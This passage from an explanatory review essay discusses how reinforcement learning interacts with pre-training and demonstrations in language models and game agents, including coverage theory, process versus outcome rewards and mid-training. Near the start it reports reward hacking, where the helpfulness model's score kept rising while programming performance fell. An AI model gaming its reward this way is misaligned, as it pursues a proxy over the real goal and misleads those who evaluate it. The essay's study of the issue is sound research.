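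Demonstrations mattered more for tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing. For these, the researchers relied on supervised data that people had helped create, and kept RL short. They used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

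### Worked reasoning in the pre-training text

R1-Zero had no demonstrations after pre-training, but its pre-training text contained many. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They write that this let the model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

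If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each training problem, its initial rate on AIME, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or about 93%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure would differ, but RL plainly had many successes to reinforce from the start. In this respect R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero, despite its name, because it learned from human work before improving through reward.

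A more serious version of the objection is that the base model was trained on the output of other AI systems. The researchers used only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added, but they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If some of those answers came from a model that already reasoned at length, R1-Zero's checking and backtracking might partly copy behavior produced by another developer's RL.

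An experiment on an older model counts against this explanation. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The RL-trained version, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. RL can therefore produce large gains in a model that could hardly have trained on the output of a reasoning model. The milder objection still applies, because Qwen2-Math had trained on plenty of worked mathematics by people and by ordinary language models.

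The pre-training text may also have included the test questions. Guo and colleagues removed about six million passages that might have overlapped with mathematics tests, but their method looks for matching runs of words, so it misses paraphrases. R1 also solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release. It could not have memorised those answers, although familiarity with similar problems could explain the score.

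### Games where human play mattered

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. At each step a program has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game lasts thousands of steps. To train AlphaStar to play it, DeepMind went back to imitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked human players, and RL then took it above 99.8% of them.

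Human games helped AlphaStar to explore. An agent that acts at random almost never builds a working economy and army, so it has little chance of discovering how well an unusual strategy works. Throughout RL, the researchers also penalised the agent for drifting from the model trained to imitate human players. Performance fell sharply in tests without the human data.

Plain self-play has a further weakness in this game because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest copy may keep cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar instead trained against a league of past and present versions, some of them trained only to find its weaknesses.

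OpenAI faced a harder exploration problem in Minecraft, where making a diamond pickaxe takes a skilled person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to infer actions from video alone. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy, VPT, to imitate the players.

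They next applied RL, with a reward for each item on the way to the diamond pickaxe. A policy with random parameters didn't even learn to collect logs reliably, which is usually the first step, because random key presses produced too few successes to learn from. The policy first trained on human video eventually made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) describes an agent, DreamerV3, that found diamonds in Minecraft without any data from human play. It learned to predict what would happen next in the game and practised on its own predictions, so it learned from everything it observed as well as from the reward. The comparison with VPT isn't direct, because DreamerV3 had a simpler set of actions and could break blocks faster, and finding a diamond is easier than making a diamond pickaxe. DreamerV3's success still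 suggests that the need for demonstrations depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the task.

### Starter demonstrations in current language models

Developers of open models still use SFT on demonstrations before RL, as in both 2026 pipelines described at the beginning, Instella-MoE and Rufus-Air. This is evidence that developers find this order practical, but it doesn't establish that RL would fail without the demonstrations. Developers also need a model that follows instructions and writes clearly, and SFT can produce one with little compute.

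Demonstrations can also come from a model. The second round of SFT for R1 used about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions that an RL-trained version of the model had written and the researchers had filtered for correctness. Most of the remaining 200,000 covered writing, translation and factual questions, and came partly from data for an earlier DeepSeek model.

### The case for learning from experience

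David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue for going much further in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, summarises the essay as a call for systems that learn from their own interactions, not solely from human data.

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation is limited because developers have already used most of the best human text, and in subjects such as mathematics and science, the discoveries people want most aren't in it. By contrast, an agent gains new experience as it acts, and better agents produce more useful experience. They imagine agents that learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. The reward would come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of from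 a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. They object to such opinions because a judge who doesn't recognise a better idea will mark it down.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. It began with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, and RL then generated about 100 million more. This is impressive support for the claim that data from experience can outgrow human data. But formal mathematics shares most of the features that made Go suitable for RL, and AlphaProof still began with human proofs.

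The argument is weaker for the everyday goals in the essay. A tutor that waits for exam results might get one reward per pupil per term. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run. If each trial took three months and a thousand ran at once, that many trials would take over 1,200 years. Such a tutor would have to learn from much more than the final score, perhaps by predicting consequences as DreamerV3 does. Exam results are also a proxy for education, and a tutor could raise them by drilling pupils on likely questions. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. This would help to correct such mistakes but would bring back human judgement.

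Other researchers have tried to remove human-written problems as well as human solutions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model invents small programming puzzles and also tries to solve them. Solving a puzzle can mean predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code checks the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is the fraction of its attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. A puzzle it solves in 1 of 8 attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one it always solves gives none.

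This supplies a stream of problems near the limit of the model's ability, much as an equally strong opponent does in Go. The model improved at both programming and mathematics without training on any human-written problems during RL. But it began as a Qwen2.5 model, which had already been pre-trained on trillions of tokens, so the "zero" in the title refers only to the data for the RL stage.

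## How much pre-training reward learning needs

*Absolute Zero* needed no human-written problems during RL, but its model could already solve some of the puzzles it invented. Suppose instead that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, and each training batch contains 4,096 attempts. About 0.4% of batches will contain a correct solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run had about 5.3 million attempts, so at this rate it would have produced about five correct solutions.

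Researchers call this the exploration problem. Long tasks make it much worse, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% about once in 8. RL can therefore help a model that isn't yet good at a task, as long as pre-training has made success common enough to occur during RL training.

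### Coverage

Coverage is the usual name for how much probability a model gives to good responses before RL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as the training data or a policy that is good at the task:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

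Cov_N is the probability that a response drawn from π is at least N times less likely under the model than under π. Lower values are better because they mean the model fails to cover less of what π produces. N corresponds roughly to the number of responses one can sample. Chen and colleagues prove that if one samples about N responses from the model and keeps the best, Cov_N governs how far the result falls short of the reference policy.

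A model can have a lower prediction loss than another and still have worse coverage. Suppose the solutions in some training data use a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and two models have learned from them:

| | Training data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.45 |
| Rare method | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
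| Loss above the minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Model A predicts the data better, and it never writes nonsense. But if a hard problem can only be solved with the rare method, Model A will solve it once in 10,000 attempts and Model B once in 20. A GRPO group of 64 attempts would contain at least one success 0.6% of the time for Model A and 96% of the time for Model B. RL could quickly remove Model B's nonsense, but it would rarely have a successful attempt from Model A to reinforce.

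The loss misses this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over all responses, while coverage looks at how often the ratio is very large. A low loss does guarantee something. If KL is the loss above the minimum, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

For Model A and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.101 and the true value is 0.10. But the bound is useless for long responses because the loss adds up over the tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and it would then take more than e¹⁰⁰ attempts for the bound to guarantee an uncovered share of at most 10%.

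Real models do far better than that, and Chen and colleagues explain why. If a model gives a training response a probability N times too low, that response adds log N to the model's loss. A model that did this to many responses would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so training for the best fit rules it out. Their main theorem shows that the coverage of the best-fitting model can improve with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the responses, even when the total loss does depend on length. They call this the coverage principle.

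The simplest example has only two possible responses. Suppose one of them makes up 1 in 10,000 of the source, and the model trains on 1,000 samples. The rare response has a 90% chance of never appearing in those samples, in which case the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though the response it fails to cover makes up only 0.01% of the source.

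The theorem assumes that some setting of the model matches the data distribution exactly, and it describes the best fit, whereas developers choose from checkpoints saved during training. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the prediction loss improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted success over many attempts better than the loss did. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Kang and others found something similar in SFT. Models with higher accuracy after SFT could end up weaker after identical RL, and success within many attempts predicted the final result much better than accuracy did.

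Nobody can measure coverage of the training data directly, because the true probability of a web page is unknown, so researchers instead give the base model a set of target problems and measure pass@k. Good coverage of the training data helps only if the data include good responses to the task. If correct solutions make up 10% of the relevant data and the model fails to cover 1% of that data, it could miss up to 10% of the correct solutions, since the missing responses might all be correct.

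### The base-model barrier

Where coverage is missing, what RL can do depends on what the reward checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied this in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, using a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise.

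If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of reward checks that RL needs grows in proportion to 1/α. This is practical when α is 1/100. For a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, a model that guesses at random has an α of 1/kᴺ, so with 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10, RL needs about 10²⁰ checks.

Their central result is that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can avoid this requirement, and better pre-training methods don't remove it either. With n labelled examples, ordinary pre-training reaches an error rate roughly proportional to 1/n. The number of checks needed to get well below that rate with outcome rewards can grow exponentially with response length, because the remaining errors may be on prompts where the base model does no better than chance.

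A process reward checks the response after each token, so the learner can try tokens in the first position until one passes, then move on to the second. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10, this takes at most 200 checks if the learner never repeats a failed token. The model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time needs about 40 tries, compared with a million under an outcome reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for a response of N tokens and a vocabulary of k, the number of checks grows with N × k under process rewards and with kᴺ under outcome rewards. With a process reward, the base model only needs a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning.

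They illustrated the difference with synthetic responses of 128 tokens. After pre-training, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² for 4 of the 32 kinds of prompt. These four probabilities were still near zero after 4,000 steps of RL with outcome rewards, at 1,024 attempts per step, while process rewards raised their average. The pair also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, and on some of them both models failed all 64 attempts. This evidence is weaker, because 64 attempts are too few to rule out rare successes.

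The barrier is a worst-case result about linear models, so it doesn't show that RL on a large network must stop there. A network may learn something from problems it can solve that helps with one it can't yet solve. The proof for process rewards also assumes a checker that can confirm whether a partial response matches the beginning of the only correct one, much like the alphabetical hints about the school founder's name. A checker for mathematical proofs is less informative, because it can usually confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

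Learned process rewards have a mixed record. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the scores of three process reward models, without using correct answers. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps, and accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports better results for agents that analyse data. Training with process rewards increased the chance of success within three attempts, but training on outcomes alone did not. With outcomes alone, the agent's behaviour became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 steps.

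### Reward after four billion tokens

RL for school mathematics can need little pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with RL, with SFT, or with SFT followed by RL.

In a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL, even though the only worked solutions the model had seen were in its pre-training text. For comparison, Instella's pre-training used nearly 1,800 times as many tokens as the earliest of these checkpoints.

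Making many attempts at each problem helps explain this result. If every problem had a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts would contain at least one success 73% of the time. However, between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported figures exclude those runs. Part of the gain may also come from learning to present an answer, since the reward covered format and the early copies couldn't reliably follow instructions.

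SFT was at a disadvantage in the main comparison because it had one worked solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues gave it all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat RL at pass@8 and pass@32. So a varied set of demonstrations can provide coverage that a model's own attempts don't, though few subjects have 23 good solutions to every problem.

Direct RL was less effective on the harder problems of MATH. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large, pre-trained on the same text, started from a higher accuracy, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the small model. Mixing another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning into the small model's pre-training made the gain from RL substantially larger. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during RL didn't change the final result.

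Relevant text mattered more than size in this comparison, which covers only one increase in size and one addition of text. A model with far more parameters might learn more from the same mathematical text. The finding fits the theory, since training on text about a subject makes correct steps in that subject more likely. The copies that more often solved a problem within k attempts before RL also tended to do so afterwards.

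### Mid-training and the edge of ability

Developers usually add such text in mid-training, shortly before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured what this stage contributes by controlling all of their models' training data. They generated arithmetic word problems set in places such as a zoo or a school, and measured difficulty by the number of operations. They first trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

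RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. The base model usually failed these but solved some of them in 128 attempts. Training on them raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on easier problems made the model more reliable on familiar tasks but didn't raise its pass@128 on them. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where successes were scarcest, was less effective. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence, and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves when given many. The set has to change as the model improves.

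They then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using about 20% of the computation for RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems like those in training, while using about 80% gave better results on the harder ones. A short period of imitation seems to have made successes common enough for RL to use the remaining computation more effectively.

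A further experiment tested how little exposure is enough. In pre-training, the models saw zoo-style problems of every length but only the simplest problems in a second setting. RL then used both settings equally. RL failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. The exact threshold probably depends on the task and on the total amount of text, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million.

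Adding a reward for correct steps also raised single-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5% on the problems with 15 to 20 operations. A program could check each step against the known solution, which may explain why this reward worked while the learned process rewards in *Don't Peek at the Answer* led to collapse.

Mid-training can also supply habits that apply to many problems. Qu summarises a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, which identified four of them:

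- verification, or checking one's own work
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same RL. One model had stopped improving under RL, but RL improved it further after Gandhi and colleagues continued its pre-training on text rich in these habits. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result by Wang and others, in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning performed comparably to stronger Qwen models after RL. Some of the differences between model families under RL may therefore come from their earlier training data.

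An agent can prepare for RL by learning from the consequences of its own actions without any reward, for example by predicting what will happen next. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents that first trained this way finished RL with higher scores on three benchmarks than agents that had only imitated experts. The gap grew during RL on one benchmark and narrowed on others, but it never reversed.

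### Mastering every part of a task

Qu tested whether RL can teach a model a whole task when the model can already carry out each step. The test used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41827 becomes 18274. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 18274 becomes 48274. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds.

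Before RL, Qu prepared several versions of three small models. Some versions learned only to move the digit, some learned both operations separately, and some also saw worked examples that combined the two. Qu then trained every version with 150 GRPO updates, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The results show the percentage of attempts at unseen problems that succeeded before and after RL.

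| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving the digit, 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

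All three models in the third row could perform either operation almost perfectly on its own. The two Qwen models still learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred worked examples were enough to change this.

Gemma looks like an exception. Before RL, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found in the training records that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. If these rare successes started the improvement, RL can work with very little coverage, as long as the successes are on training problems. A developer who measured coverage only on test problems would have predicted that RL would fail.

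The models didn't strictly need to master each skill separately either. Those in the second row almost always failed when asked only to add three, but they sometimes did it correctly within a longer sequence. After RL, they solved between 17% and 40% of the problems. Qu concludes that the experiments don't yet show that testing the individual skills predicts anything that complete solutions don't.

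These results seem to conflict with the zoo and school problems, where models needed only a few simple examples in a new setting for RL to teach them to write long solutions. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' models had already learned to write long solutions in the first setting, and their RL problems ranged from 2 operations to 20. Success on short problems could prepare the model for slightly longer ones. Qu's problems all combined the two operations, so the model had no easier problems to start with. Both studies used small models on artificial tasks, and neither shows how many complete solutions a large model would need in ordinary mathematics or programming.

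### Cloning for later improvement

Developers could train a policy differently if they plan to follow it with RL than if they plan to use it as it is. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this for robots in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. In their theoretical setting, ordinary cloning copies the observed frequency of each action. If a demonstrator reached a junction three times and turned left each time, the cloned robot will always turn left there. But a demonstrator who turns right 20% of the time has a 51% chance of turning left three times in a row. If a better route requires the right turn, the robot will never discover that route from its own attempts.

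To rule this out, Wagenmaker and colleagues require the policy π to satisfy

$$\pi(a\mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$$

for every action a in every situation s, where π_β is the demonstrator's policy. If γ is 0.1, the robot may need ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to take a given action, but it will take it eventually. They prove that cloning can fail this condition at every γ above zero. In their example, if the demonstrations are too few, then half the time the cloned policy has no access to a near-optimal one, and no number of its own attempts can put that right.

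Making the robot occasionally act at random would restore coverage, but it would disrupt most long attempts. With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts would contain none. Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the demonstrations give little evidence of what to do. It starts by assuming the demonstrator might do anything, updates that assumption using the recorded actions, and trains the policy on the result.

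For a junction with four possible actions, a uniform starting assumption means adding one to each count. After three left turns, the probability of turning left is (3 + 1)/(3 + 4), or 57%, and each of the other actions gets 14%. After 300 left turns, the probability of turning left is 301/304, or 99%. The robot therefore follows the demonstrator closely in situations with many recorded examples and explores more in the others. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a policy of this kind achieves coverage while performing no worse than the clone before RL. In simulated and real robot tasks, starting from such a policy made later RL significantly more effective, and the training before RL was still ordinary supervised learning.

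They didn't test language models, which learn from far more data and rarely rule out a token completely. But SFT on a few thousand examples could make a language model as overconfident as Model A. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies in which language models with lower prediction loss performed worse after further training.

### Reward from the beginning

All this work treats pre-training as preparation for RL, but Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that predicting text also does harm. Most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a model can lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to occur together. RL that starts from these habits may then get stuck at a poor local optimum, where no small change improves the model. They propose training a reasoning model with RL from the start and keeping factual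 knowledge in a separate memory that the model learns to search.

Researchers who argue that current models' reasoning is too closely tied to familiar text gave six models simple programming tasks in two obscure languages. The prompts explained the full rules and gave examples. In a language with only eight commands, OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL training, wrote correct programs to print two-letter words 71% of the time after one example. The other five models managed 3% at most. All six did badly at sorting a list. In the other language, Befunge, o1 was no better than several models without its RL training, and every model failed almost completely at computing factorials and Fibonacci numbers.

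The first result suggests that RL can help a model apply what it knows in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't show that pre-training was a handicap, since o1 was pre-trained too. Han and colleagues test that claim more directly with Go on a small 9 × 9 board, and report that copying expert games before RL limited what RL could find. AlphaGo Master is a partial counterexample, because it started from human games and still far surpassed human play.

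Han and colleagues concede that RL from random parameters is infeasible in natural language, which has a vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of only 10, a random three-token answer would be right once in 1,000 attempts. They therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, gradually adding tokens and difficulty, and then applying the resulting reasoning skills to language. The first stage looks feasible, but it is uncertain whether skills learned on small artificial puzzles would help with ordinary language, and their experiments don't test this.

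A less radical approach still trains on text but adds a reward. According to Bansal and colleagues, methods such as Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) and RLP have the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a document. Another method scores the model's reasoning about the next sentence against the text that follows. These methods turn ordinary text into a very large supply of small problems with known answers.

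One possible reward is the increase in the log-probability of the true next token. Suppose a document contains "17 × 24 = 408", and the model gives 408 a probability of 5% when it predicts directly and 80% after writing out the multiplication. The reward for that reasoning would be log(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Reasoning that raised the probability only to 6% would still get a small reward, so the model could improve even while it was unlikely to get the whole answer right. This eases the exploration problem, but a network with random parameters would write gibberish before each token, so it would probably need some training on ordinary next-token prediction first.

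The extra reasoning also takes a lot of compute. If a model writes 200 tokens before each prediction, it has to generate 200 tokens for every document token it learns from this way. For many tokens, such as the second half of a common name, reasoning helps too little to justify the compute. And because the reward depends on matching the document, a model whose reasoning correctly avoided an author's mistake would lose reward.

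Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler combination that leaves both objectives unchanged. At each step, their algorithm applies the average of an RL update and an update from SFT on worked solutions. At every stage of pre-training they tested, this gave the highest pass@32 of any method limited to one worked solution per problem. It also preserved the model's performance outside mathematics, which fell by 5 to 8 percentage points with methods that had a separate SFT stage. Single-attempt accuracy was lower than with RL or SFT alone, so the combination widened the range of successful solutions the model could produce but didn't make it produce them more reliably.

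## Whether reward creates strategies or selects existing ones

Whether RL creates strategies or only selects ones that the base model already had depends partly on what counts as a new solution.

A solution might be new because the base model never wrote it in any of the attempts researchers sampled. It might be new only in practice, because the base model writes it too rarely to be useful. Or the base model might be able to carry out every part of the solution but never have combined them.

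Taken literally, "never" is too strict a test, since even a network with random parameters would write a correct proof eventually. "Never" therefore has to mean "never in k attempts", and that leaves room for doubt. If a model fails k times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/k, because

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{k}\right)^k \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

A run of 128 failures is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and a run of 1,024 failures with a rate of up to 0.3%.

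### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence for selection comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. The mathematics comparisons started from true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts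 (pass@256) fell.

It may seem odd that a model can get better on average and yet solve fewer problems. Suppose a test has just two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one and worse at the other:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

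Expected reward rises by a large amount here, so an algorithm that maximises it has no reason to protect the 2% on problem B.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. They compared six RL algorithms and found little difference between them. With every algorithm, the trained model solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the base model solved at least once in 256. So even if RL only selects from solutions the base model can already produce, it misses many of the correct ones.

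Some of the base models' successes may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that could narrow the answer down to 50 candidates would succeed 92% of the time with only 128 guesses. A base model may also benefit more from luck than the version trained with reinforcement learning, because its answers are more varied.

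Yue and colleagues tested whether luck explained the correct answers by reading the solutions to problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and had at least one sound solution to 23. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had sound solutions to 4 of 6. Luck therefore seems to explain only a few of the successes on these problems. But the AIME sample is tiny, and in this check they didn't repeat the comparison at large k counting only sound solutions.

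The base models also overtook the RL-trained ones in programming, where guessing is less of a concern because a program rarely passes a whole test suite by accident. However, one of those comparisons started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through RL, so its "base" abilities may owe a good deal to reward.

Newer models show a milder version of the pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and measured the percentage of problems they solved on a set of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

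| Attempts | 4B, base | 4B, after RL | 8B, base | 8B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The smaller base model needed about four attempts to do as well as the trained model did in one, and about 128 to do as well as it did in 64. With 256 attempts each, the two did equally well. On this evidence, RL reduced the number of attempts the model needed but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve.

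### Longer training and longer solutions

The main evidence that reward creates strategies comes from ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for longer and periodically replaces the reference model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how such models work, reports that ProRL produced solutions absent from the base model. The ProRL paper claims that its models solve some problems that the base model fails however many attempts it gets. But its published curves stop at 256 attempts, and 256 failures on a problem rule out only base-model success rates above about 1.2%.

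Even a much lower success rate needn't mean that RL taught the model anything of a new kind. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model chooses the right step 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

and nobody will ever see it succeed. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95%, the model solves the problem with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The solution has gone from unreachable to common, but the base model already took every one of its steps one time in ten.

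This is a good reply to the claim that RL must have invented something. It doesn't show that the problems in ProRL were of this kind, which would require measuring the base model's success at each step. It also doesn't explain how RL could have improved the steps. The 20-step problem itself would never have produced a reward, so the model would have had to improve on shorter problems that use the same steps.

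The reply is also a larger concession than it may seem, because strategy is the choice of what to do next. A model that picks the right step 95% of the time has a far better strategy than one that picks it 10% of the time, even if both know the same steps. Similarly, a chess grandmaster has a better strategy than a beginner, though both have the same legal moves.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and RL makes the new way of reasoning reliable. Since the teacher introduced the new patterns, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extended the range of problems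 a model could solve. It is weaker evidence about what reward can do by itself.

### Putting known skills together

A model that can compute f(x) and g(x) may still be unable to compute f(g(x)). For example, suppose g removes the first letter of a word and f reverses a word. Then g turns "stone" into "tone", and f turns "tone" into "enot". Someone who can do each may never have thought of doing one after the other.

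In a 2025 paper whose title begins *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and others argue that RL teaches this kind of combination. Summarising that paper and a similar study by Cheng and others, Hu and colleagues report that in artificial tasks, RL generalised to unfamiliar problems when SFT had first taught the separate skills, but generalised poorly when SFT had taught complete solutions. After RL, a larger share of the remaining errors were in the single skills, which suggests that the models had got better at organising those skills.

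*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the same arithmetic as the 20-step example. If a model performs each of five steps correctly 30% of the time, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, which is about 70 times as high.

To test this, the researchers trained models only on single-step problems and then gave them problems that took two to five steps. They invented four systems of symbols so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters in each position, with A as 0 and Z as 25. A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B, because 25 + 2 is 27, which wraps round to 1. The other systems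 used coded directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. GRPO ran for 100 training steps, with rewards only for single-step problems.

Before RL, the models failed all 128 attempts at some of the combined problems. After RL, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

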